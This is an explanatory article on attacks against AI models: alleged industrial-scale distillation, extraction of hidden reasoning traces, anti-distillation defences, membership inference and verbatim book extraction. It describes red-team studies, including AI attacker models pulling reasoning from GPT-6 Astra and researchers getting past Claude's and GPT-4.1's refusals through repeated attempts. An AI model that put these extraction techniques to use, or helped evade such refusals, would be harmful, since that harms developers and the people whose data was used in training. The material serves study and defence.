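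On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, rather than a supplement to it. That claim is much stronger than Anthropic's counts can support.

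The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. According to the agencies, DeepSeek took data from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models V3 and R1. But of those models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Even if "mid-2025" includes August, Sonnet 4.5 was released after that period.

The original versions of DeepSeek's models are even harder to reconcile with the list of 12 American models. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least nine of the 12 did not exist yet, so they cannot have helped to train the version of R1 that first alarmed American companies. The only candidates are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini", which is not the name of any OpenAI product.

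The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept updating V3 until December, so it would have had time to use data from every model on the list if the campaign lasted longer than the agencies state. The accusation could then still be true, but it would not explain how DeepSeek first caught up.

The list for Moonshot has problems too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so nobody needed to evade a restriction to train on its outputs. It also counts one Google image model twice, once as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and once under its nickname, Nano Banana.

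A more interesting claim is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. DW reported that Kimi K3 rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks and beat it on some. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Yu and colleagues were already comparing their model with Kimi K3 on 29 July. Moonshot therefore had at most seven weeks to collect the answers, train on them and release the result. That is enough time to improve particular skills late in training, but hardly enough to build a frontier model.

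### How much of the progress comes from distillation

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. According to AsiaOne, two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu in July 2026. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign as a sign of unease about Chinese progress, especially in open models, and as a new round of technology controls.

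DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model, like most others, had trained on web pages, some of which contain AI-written text. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions in November 2026.

The American government's accusations may not be independent of the companies' own. An April 2026 White House memo accusing China of industrial-scale distillation appeared to rest on American AI companies' suspicions, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). The agencies may have had other intelligence by September, but they did not publish an estimate of how well any Chinese model would have performed without distillation.

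At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would come to about 300 million tokens, roughly 1/50,000 of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. This ratio understates the exchanges' influence, because a carefully chosen example late in training has far more effect than a random web page. A fairer comparison is with DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 into smaller models, which used about 800,000 examples. The exchanges number less than a fifth of that, and some were grades or rewritten political answers.

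A dataset of 150,000 exchanges is small for a company trying to build a leading general model. It would be ample for an experiment or a narrow skill, given that 1,000 examples were enough to improve the mathematics model in *s1*. The 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax and the 28.8 million attributed to Alibaba far exceed the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used, so their size is no reason to dismiss them.

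Some of a student model's improvement after distillation can come from extra practice on well-chosen tasks, which a company could get without a rival's model. Even a large dataset therefore doesn't show how much the teacher contributed. Yu and colleagues trained one student on a stronger Chinese model's outputs and another on outputs from the student's own base model, and both reached the same score in financial reasoning. This was one company's test in one field, and the result might be different for tasks that the student can't yet do at all.

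Epoch AI estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs reduces the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold, which puts it between the two sides. A threefold reduction would matter a great deal to a Chinese company that can't buy enough advanced chips, but the company would still need a third of the compute and most of the engineering.

Imitation also becomes less useful as the student model catches up. If Kimi K3 does better than Claude on some tests, copying Claude's answers cannot fully explain those results. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs. CNAS is more worried that the gains will accumulate. MiniMax says its M2.7 model took part in its own training, so abilities taken from one American model could help a Chinese company build the next generation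 itself.

The evidence fits "one factor" better than "the critical core", at least for DeepSeek. MiniMax and Alibaba, whose alleged campaigns were about 90 and 190 times as large, are harder to judge.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI has concentrated on protecting its models' reasoning. In an internal test, six AI models acted as attackers, with the same information as an outside user, and adapted their approach to the replies. They obtained reasoning about an earlier question in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. For a question the model was currently answering, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

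The model and the defences both changed between the two tests, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from each. Real attackers may also be more inventive than the six models. If the 0.2% rate held, a million attempts would still produce 2,000 traces, twice as many as *s1* used. OpenAI tries to prevent campaigns on that scale by closing several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

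Anthropic announced in October 2026 that new filters had cut the reasoning people extracted on its own platform to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of the earlier level. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic said it wrongly blocked under 0.1% of requests, while OpenAI's November report gave no such figure. That rate could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes per million legitimate requests, and Anthropic charges for the requests it blocks.

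These restrictions also harm customers who have done nothing wrong. When a program shortens or edits the earlier part of a conversation, OpenAI's newer models may lose their previous reasoning and have to redo it, which takes longer and costs more. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A summary may leave out the step that would have made somebody stop the agent.

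Stronger protection for the full traces doesn't remove the information in summaries and answers. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually test a defence too early, straight after distillation, although a real copier would then use reinforcement learning. Some defences that looked effective failed after this training. The paper concludes that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough for a copier to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. OpenAI's results on SEC-bench Pro also suggest that early tests can mislead, since the summaries seemed almost useless for training before reinforcement learning.

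### Altering the answers

A provider can also change its answers so that they remain useful to a reader but are less useful for training a student model. The American agencies recommend making these changes subtly when a company suspects distillation.

Antidistillation sampling, a technique from 2025, relies on a language model usually having several acceptable ways to continue a text. The provider favours the continuations that would most harm a student model trained on them, and estimates that harm with a stand-in student of its own. In simplified form, it multiplies each token's probability by e^(λh), where h is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength of the defence, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

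Suppose a model has three possible continuations: a clear one with a probability of 50%, a clumsy but correct one with 40%, and a mistake with 10%. The clear continuation has h = 0 and the other two have h = 1. With λ = 1, the probabilities become about 27%, 58% and 15%. The student trains on more clumsy reasoning, but the customer gets the mistake 15% of the time instead of 10%. A larger λ would protect the model better but make its answers worse. Later methods, including lossless anti-distillation sampling (2026), have tried to avoid this trade-off.

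The provider also doesn't know how the copier will train the real student. Haghifam and colleagues (2026) found that adaptive students, which take the defence into account, can undo some of these protections. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, found that the simpler methods of rewording the answers or inserting misleading material were mostly ineffective even against attackers who made no attempt to get around them.

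Altered answers are a particular problem for legitimate customers whom the provider wrongly suspects, because they may never find out why their code is slightly worse. If they got an error message instead, they would know to complain. Customers can limit the damage by testing the code and rejecting what fails, but a copier can run the same tests before training and keep only the repairs that work, as in the example of the 20,000 bug reports. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that consider a batch of requests together could be more effective than changes to individual answers.

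## Recovering training data through queries

A model's answers can reveal some of its training data, even though the model keeps no files of that data. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a language model's weights as storing statistical relationships learned from the data. Sometimes these relationships are strong enough for the model to reproduce a training text. More often they only make the model's outputs slightly different for training records than for new ones, and an attacker can try to measure that difference.

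### What training leaves behind

Training improves a model's predictions on new records only as far as they share patterns with the training records. A model with enough parameters also fits the quirks of individual training records. Suppose the bank replaces the toy fraud model with a large neural network. The network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for an odd but genuine payment from its training data, and 0.80 for an equally odd payment it never trained on. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability, is 0.01 for the first payment and 0.22 for the second.

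A language model can memorise a passage word for word. The probability that it produces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.5, the chance of producing the whole passage is about one in a thousand trillion. If training has raised each probability to 0.99, the chance is about 60%.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Grimmelmann, 2024) counts a text as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), larger models memorise more, and so do models whose training data contain the same text many times. But models can also memorise rare or unique sequences.

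### Three kinds of disclosure

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups three attacks together because each uses a model to recover information about its training data, though the kind of information they reveal is quite different.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record | Whether the developer trained on it |
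| Verbatim extraction | Often a few opening words | Text from the training data |
| Model inversion | The name of a class | What a typical member of the class looks like |

In model inversion, an attacker might adjust an image until a face-recognition model gives a high confidence score for a particular employee. If all the training photographs in that employee's class show one person, the resulting image may resemble that person, but it need not match any of the photographs. A class such as "dog" covers many different animals, so the result would be a generic dog.

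Researchers also use the term for inferring a hidden fact about a person from a model's output. If a model has learned a real link between a visible trait and a genetic disease, anybody can apply that link to anyone with the trait. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, point out that this affects even people whose records the developer never used. Leaving a person's record out of the training data would therefore not protect them.

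### Testing whether a record was in the training data

The simplest membership test compares the model's loss on a record with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the test classifies the payment with a loss of 0.01 as a training record and the one with a loss of 0.22 as a new record.

Shokri and colleagues used a more elaborate method. They built target models with Google's and Amazon's training services, so they knew which records each model had trained on, and attacked them only through queries. They also trained "shadow" models on similar data and used the outputs to teach another model to distinguish training records from new ones. On targets trained with 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for guessing. It still reached 90% against Google's models when the researchers trained their shadow models only on synthetic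 records. Accuracy was over 70% on hospital records from Texas.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reports that a much simpler threshold test, which assumes less about the attacker, was almost as accurate.

However, average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 patients with a certain disease, and an attacker has records of 100,000 people, including those patients. Anyone the attacker correctly identifies as part of the training data has the disease.

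| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients it identifies (true-positive rate) | 80% | 5% |
| Other people it wrongly flags (false-positive rate) | 20% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of each | 80% | 52% |
| Patients flagged | 800 | 50 |
| Other people flagged | 19,800 | 10 |
| Share of flagged people who are patients | 4% | 83% |

Test A looks much better on average, but 96% of the people it flags were not in the training data. Test B misses most patients but exposes 50 people with considerable confidence. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should report how many training records a test finds at a very low false-positive rate.

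The threshold test was 60% accurate at distinguishing the 25,000 small pictures used to train a classifier from 25,000 new ones. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should be the easiest to identify as training pictures, the test was right only 48% of the time, because easy pictures have a low loss whether or not the model has trained on them.

Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the target with reference models, some trained on the record and some not. Say an unusual payment has an average loss of 0.2 in models trained on it and 1.5 in the others. If the target's loss on that payment is 0.3, the target probably trained on it. An ordinary €20 supermarket payment might have a loss of 0.01 in both groups, so an attacker can't tell from a low loss whether the target trained on it. At low false-positive rates, this method found ten times as many training records as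 earlier attacks.

### Membership tests on language models

Language models are harder targets because they learn from enormous datasets and often process each text only once. To find out how well the best tests could work, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They measured success by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random new one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

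In realistic conditions, with one pass through the data and 128 reference models, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. It rose to 0.80 when a model was trained on the same data ten times. Training 128 reference models as large as a frontier model would be so expensive that real attackers would have to use weaker tests.

Some studies of weaker tests had reported an AUC of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues explain that these studies used texts from before the model's training cut-off as training texts and later texts as new ones. A test can then succeed by detecting differences between older and newer writing, such as references to recent events, rather than membership. In controlled comparisons, where both groups came from the same source, the weaker tests often did little better than guessing.

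An attacker who identifies a training text through membership inference may still be unable to extract it. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test rated most likely to be training texts, 713 were. Yet extracting even the easiest of those would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Membership tests work better on fine-tuned models, which a company has trained further on a smaller dataset, such as its own records. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.83 across six datasets. On one dataset, the test identified 19.8% of training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the hospital example, such a test would flag 198 patients and 990 other people, so five out of six flags would be wrong. It would be more useful to an attacker who had already narrowed the list of candidates.

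These tests also need the model's loss on a text of the attacker's choice, which requires probabilities that most commercial services now withhold.

### Books from production models

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 could reproduce training text word for word, including personal contact details. Two years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT while it was in public use. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, and the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

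In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered much longer texts in August and September 2025. They gave four commercial models only the opening of a book, then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
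|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, and the researchers needed 258 attempts to get past Claude's refusals and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more by starting again at each chapter, so the 4% partly reflects GPT-4.1's safeguards rather than how much it had memorised.

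Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright in the United States. But the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, and most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and the attack failed at the first step on all four models.

Ordinary users seldom see anything like this. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining regurgitation* that this rate, 0.00012%, is still disputed. Even if it is correct, it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could obtain, because most people don't use chatbots to extract training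 data.

Models can also memorise code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

### Memorised or merely predictable

A model can reproduce a sentence from a book without having memorised it if the sentence is easy to guess. To separate memorisation from guessing, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from an open model's training data with 5,000 written after its training had ended. Given the preceding text, the model produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones. It could not have memorised the later passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could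 be lucky guesses. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

The same researchers estimated that another open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. The rest of the memorised text was more probable than comparable text the same author wrote after the training cut-off, but still far too improbable to appear in practice. An attacker sending a thousand queries a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe to extract a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. The model had memorised effectively none of *Killer Instinct*, another of the four books they tested.

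This distinction matters for a dispute about fine-tuning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning three leading models on some books and then giving them plot summaries of others. The models appeared to reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, one of the researchers behind the Harry Potter experiment, objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 attempts at every excerpt. The summaries also supplied many of the right names and events. In a control experiment with models fine-tuned on synthetic stories, the same measure gave 19.4% for one book, a level *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* had called near zero.

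Cooper accepts that the longest passages, up to about 460 words, are real extraction. But an attacker would need the book to write the summaries and order the fragments. Cooper estimates that querying one of the three models cost at least $11,500 for 81 books, or about $140 per book.

### Deduplication, output filters and differential privacy

Deduplication means removing repeated text before training. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that it made language models produce memorised text about ten times less often, without making them less accurate. Finding the duplicates takes computing power, but the developer saves some by not training on them. The method is less effective for a famous book, because thousands of web pages may quote different parts of it, and it does not protect a secret that appears only once.

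An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks text that matches a protected source. It can be added without retraining the model, but the memorised text stays in the weights. A filter that looks for exact matches also misses copies with a word or two changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that an early Llama model completed exactly about one time in seven. Also counting two slightly different versions raised this to more than one in three. A looser filter would catch those versions but would also block more legitimate quotations. Neither kind of filter prevents membership inference, which doesn't require the model to output the record.

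Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model. During training, the developer caps the size of each record's contribution to every adjustment of the parameters, then adds random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. For any set S of possible trained models, the method guarantees that

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

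Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The formula also limits the true-positive rate of membership tests to e^ε times their false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a test can find at most about 0.27% of training records. With ε = 8, the limit is about 298%, so the formula guarantees no protection, although real attacks may find far fewer records than it allows.

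Stronger privacy requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, and said it was about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee also covers one record at a time, so it weakens if the same secret appears in many records. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports extracting an identity number from a small model even after training with this kind of noise. This is consistent with the theory, since a guarantee with a large ε permits a good deal of leakage.

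### When the data are worth the trouble

Training data are worth extracting only if the attacker can't get them more cheaply elsewhere. A new copy of Harry Potter costs much less than the $120 that Ahmed and colleagues spent extracting the book from Claude. Extracting it from Gemini cost them $2.44, less than most bookshops charge, but almost a quarter of the text was missing. Texts that appear many times in the training data are generally the easiest to extract, and they also tend to be easy to find on the web or in a shop.

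Extraction is also a poor way to obtain a whole dataset. Even if a model could output DeepSeek V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens without errors or repetition, buying them at $15 per million tokens would cost $222 million. A rival could collect many of the same web pages directly.

Attackers value private records more, such as a hospital's patient notes or a company's emails, because they can't buy or scrape them. But most of these records appear only once in the training data, which makes extraction less likely. The risk is higher for details that recur, such as a phone number at the bottom of thousands of emails, and for models fine-tuned over many passes through a small dataset. A competitor who wanted all of the bank's labelled payments would still learn far more by stealing the database than by querying the model. A membership test wouldn't help, because the competitor would already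 need to have the payments to test them.

Evidence that a developer trained on a particular text can be valuable. An author who sues already has the text, but a long passage recovered through queries could help prove that the developer trained on it. Lemley and Cooper count more than 100 pending lawsuits over copyright and generative AI in which such evidence could matter. They expect American courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

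## How attacks on models compare with attacks on source code

Source code is the text programmers write, in a language such as Python or C, to tell a computer what to do. Customers rarely see it. They usually either receive a compiled program, which is the code translated into machine instructions that people can barely read, or use the program over the internet and see only its output.

Palo Alto Networks contrasts models with source code by comparing a model's behaviour with a program's text. But attackers can also steal a model's parameter file or probe a running program. A fair comparison would match the parameter file with the source code, and the model's behaviour with the running program's.

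### Why attackers steal source code

Reading the code is often the quickest way to find a flaw. Suppose a bank's program numbers payments with a 32-bit counter. After more than four billion payments, the counter returns to zero and the program confuses the next payment with an old one. Someone reading the code might notice the missing check within minutes, while an outsider making ordinary payments would need to make billions to trigger the flaw.

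The American company F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and protect traffic to large organisations' websites and internal systems. In October 2025 it disclosed that hackers working for a government had gained long-term access to the systems on which it develops BIG-IP. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, the hackers took parts of the source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), warned that the hackers could study the code for unknown flaws and write exploits for them. It added that a successful exploit could expose passwords and keys stored on a customer's device.

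F5 said that none of the undisclosed flaws it knew of were critical, and that it knew of no attacks using them. The notes on unfixed flaws may still have been worth more to the thieves than the code, because F5's engineers had already found the flaws.

It is hard to tell from outside whether stolen code led to a later attack. In March 2026 New Zealand's cybersecurity agency relayed reports that attackers were exploiting a BIG-IP flaw to run their own code on the devices. The flaw had previously been officially classified as less serious, able only to make a device unavailable (NCSC's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026)). Attackers often find such flaws without source code, by comparing a program before and after a patch, so the timing does not prove that they used stolen code, although it looks suspicious.

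Code can also contain passwords and access keys that programmers left in it. In late 2020 the hackers who had tampered with software from SolarWinds, a supplier to thousands of organisations, used an internal account at Microsoft to look through its source code. Microsoft (2021) reported that their search terms suggested they were looking for such secrets. They viewed only a few files in most of the collections they reached, but downloaded small parts of the code for Azure, Intune and Exchange. Microsoft checked those collections and found no working passwords.

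Microsoft (2020) told customers that it does not rely on secret source code for security and assumes that attackers know the code. Auguste Kerckhoffs applied the same idea to military ciphers in 1883, arguing that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, as long as the key stays secret. Microsoft's claim is plausible, since banks and governments depend on Linux, whose code anyone can read, although the company had an interest in calming its customers. Okta, which makes login software for companies, gave the same assurance after an attacker copied its code, according to The Record's *GitHub incident allowed attacker to copy Okta's source code*.

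Jake Williams, the founder of a security firm, told Dark Reading in *Microsoft Source Code Exposed* that many software vendors, including security vendors, rely on the secrecy of their code. A company that never expected outsiders to read its code has probably been less careful about what it put in it.

Other thieves want the product itself, or money for not releasing it. In February 2021, extortionists told the Polish game studio CD Projekt that they had copied the source code of *Cyberpunk 2077* and other games. They threatened to sell or publish it, but the studio refused to pay.

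In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code spread quickly. Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, but one programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages (The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*). The leak showed competitors in detail how Anthropic directs its models when they work as agents, but it did not expose the models themselves, whose parameters stay on servers.

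Source code can also reveal details about a model that are hard to learn by querying it. A hacker obtained code from Suno, a company whose models generate music, and the code reportedly showed how Suno collected millions of songs for training. Suno confirmed a security incident but said it mainly involved outdated code, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*.

### Stealing a parameter file

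In a 2024 analysis, RAND listed 38 ways to obtain the parameters of an advanced model, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Only model extraction and distillation rely on the model's answers. The experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, but they differed little about the feasibility of ordinary hacking.

A thief can use a stolen parameter file almost at once, given chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the file's structure may reveal. The owner can't monitor or restrict what the stolen copy does. Stolen training code is less immediately useful, because the thief still needs the data and computing power to train a model.

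The techniques developers use to build and improve models can be worth more in the long run than a model's parameters. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. A parameter file gives the thief one model, whereas a better training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

Techniques are also harder to guard than parameters. A company can keep its parameters on a few servers and off employees' laptops, but its techniques exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. In early 2023, a hacker reportedly got into an internal forum at OpenAI and took details of how its technology was designed, though apparently no training data or algorithms (ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024)).

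A large model's size gives its owner some protection against theft that smaller models lack. At 40 characters a line, the 500,000 lines of Claude Code come to about 20 megabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in under two seconds. RAND puts frontier model files in the terabytes. One terabyte would take about 22 hours on the same connection, long enough for an alert defender to notice. A thief who compressed the file heavily and accepted slightly worse answers might need only an hour or so.

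There are few publicly confirmed cases. In 2024 RAND counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. The sources it cites concern Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta gave Llama's parameters to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online within about a week. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked the company's model. Both developers had given the file to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into their servers.

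The break-in at NovelAI, a service that generates stories and pictures, is a better example of theft. NovelAI announced in October 2022 that somebody had broken into its code repositories. Its owner, Anlatan, later asked GitHub to remove links to its leaked model and development code, and said the same user had distributed them before. The thief evidently reached the code and parameters together, which is unsurprising when a company stores both in the same place.

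### Probing software from outside

People often learn how a program works by using it. Suppose a courier's website calculates prices with a formula hidden in its source code. A competitor suspects that the price is a fixed fee plus charges per kilogram and per kilometre, and asks for three quotes to work out the three amounts.

| Weight | Distance | Quote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 100 km | €9.20 |
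| 2 kg | 100 km | €10.40 |
| 1 kg | 200 km | €12.20 |

The extra kilogram costs €1.20 and the extra 100 kilometres cost €3, or €0.03 per kilometre. Subtracting both charges from the first quote leaves a fixed fee of €5. The same calculation recovers a small logistic model from its scores. It works whether a programmer or a training algorithm chose the three numbers. A fourth quote would test whether the formula has this form.

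The competitor now has the pricing rule but not the source code. The original code might contain comments, a different order of calculation, or a discount for one customer that the quotes never triggered. Model extraction has a similar limit, because different parameters can produce identical answers.

Programmers have recovered far more complicated behaviour in this way. In the 1990s Andrew Tridgell and others wrote Samba, which lets other computers share files with Windows machines, without access to Microsoft's source code. They recorded messages between machines, then sent their own and used the replies, including the error codes, to work out which commands existed and what they did. This is reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished product functions by studying it, and the law treats it differently from theft.

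Software can also automate much of this work. In 1987 Dana Angluin published a method for learning a finite-state machine, a system that moves between a limited number of states in response to inputs, such as a cash machine that waits for a card, then a code, then an amount. The method sends sequences of inputs, builds a diagram that fits the replies, and looks for a sequence whose reply contradicts the diagram.

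In 2015 Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll applied automated learning of this kind to implementations of TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites. They inferred diagrams from the programs' replies, looked for paths that should not exist, and found new security flaws in three of the implementations. Their tests went beyond normal use because they sent messages in the wrong order, but the researchers didn't have to break in to see the replies.

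Attackers can even recover secrets that the programmers meant to protect. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher found that some web servers returned a distinctive error when a decrypted message had the wrong format. An attacker could decrypt a recorded session by sending around a million altered messages and observing which ones caused the error. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered the private key of a server running OpenSSL over a local network by measuring how long the server took to reply. Stealing the source code would have been pointless, since OpenSSL's code is public.

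Palo Alto Networks' contrast is therefore wrong if it means that outsiders can't probe software. It is right only in that queries don't return a program's source code, but they don't return a large model's parameter file either.

### What makes a function learnable

How easily an attacker can copy a system through queries depends on how much each answer reveals about the answers to other queries. For a linear model with d inputs, d + 1 well-chosen queries with exact scores are enough to work out every other answer. By contrast, if a program accepts one secret 128-bit string and rejects everything else, each wrong guess rules out only one of 2¹²⁸ possible strings. Finding the secret takes about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average. At a billion guesses a second, that would take nearly 400 billion times the age of the universe.

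A program that checks guesses against a 16-byte secret keeps it safe only if it reveals nothing except whether a guess is right. Suppose the program compares one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. A guess with the right first byte then takes slightly longer to fail. The attacker tries up to 256 values for that byte, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the next. Finding all 16 bytes takes at most 4,096 different guesses, although the attacker may have to repeat each one many times to average out random delays. Programmers prevent this by making the program compare every byte before it replies.

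A program that accepts only one 128-bit string is very easy to copy approximately. A copy that rejects every string is wrong on only one of the 2¹²⁸ inputs, so it has almost perfect fidelity on random inputs, but it is useless to an attacker who needs the accepted string. To show that some functions are hard to copy even approximately, theorists need a function whose answers all look unpredictable.

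#### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function Fₖ is easy to compute for anyone who knows its key k. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell its outputs from those of a truly random function R, which assigns a random bit to each new input and returns the same bit whenever that input is repeated. In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct pseudorandom functions from a simpler cryptographic tool.

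Let A be any efficient test that sends queries to an unknown function and then outputs 1 or 0. The definition requires that

|P(A outputs 1 when it queries Fₖ) − P(A outputs 1 when it queries R)|

be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows.

It follows that nobody can efficiently learn Fₖ from queries. Suppose somebody had a learning algorithm that could query Fₖ for a while and then predict its one-bit answer to a new input correctly 60% of the time. We could turn the algorithm into a test:

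1. Let it query an unknown function.
2. Ask it to predict the answer to an input it has not tried.
3. Query that input, and output 1 if the prediction was right.

If the unknown function is Fₖ, the test outputs 1 in 60% of cases. If it is R, the test outputs 1 in exactly 50%, because the coin toss for a new input is independent of the earlier ones. The definition rules out this difference of 10 percentage points, so the learning algorithm cannot exist. The argument covers every efficient learning method, including those not yet invented.

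The proof assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. Nobody has proved this, and doing so would also prove that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in mathematics. Cryptographers still treat standard ciphers such as AES as pseudorandom because decades of attempts to distinguish them from random have failed.

Both models and ordinary programs can compute functions that are learnable from queries or functions that aren't. A neural network can imitate any digital circuit, so somebody could build one that computes AES with a secret key among its parameters. If its inputs and outputs were only ones and zeros, queries would not reveal the key. Most ordinary programs, such as the courier's price calculator, are much easier to learn.

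#### Why useful models are usually learnable

Training a fraud model works only because similar payments tend to deserve similar scores. The same regularity lets the thief use the scores of some payments to infer the scores of similar ones that nobody has sent to the model.

Developers train a model on a limited number of examples, and it learns a good approximation of the real pattern. A thief can do much the same by training a copy on the model's answers. Those answers may even be easier to learn from than the original labels, because the model is consistent where the bank's records contain mistakes.

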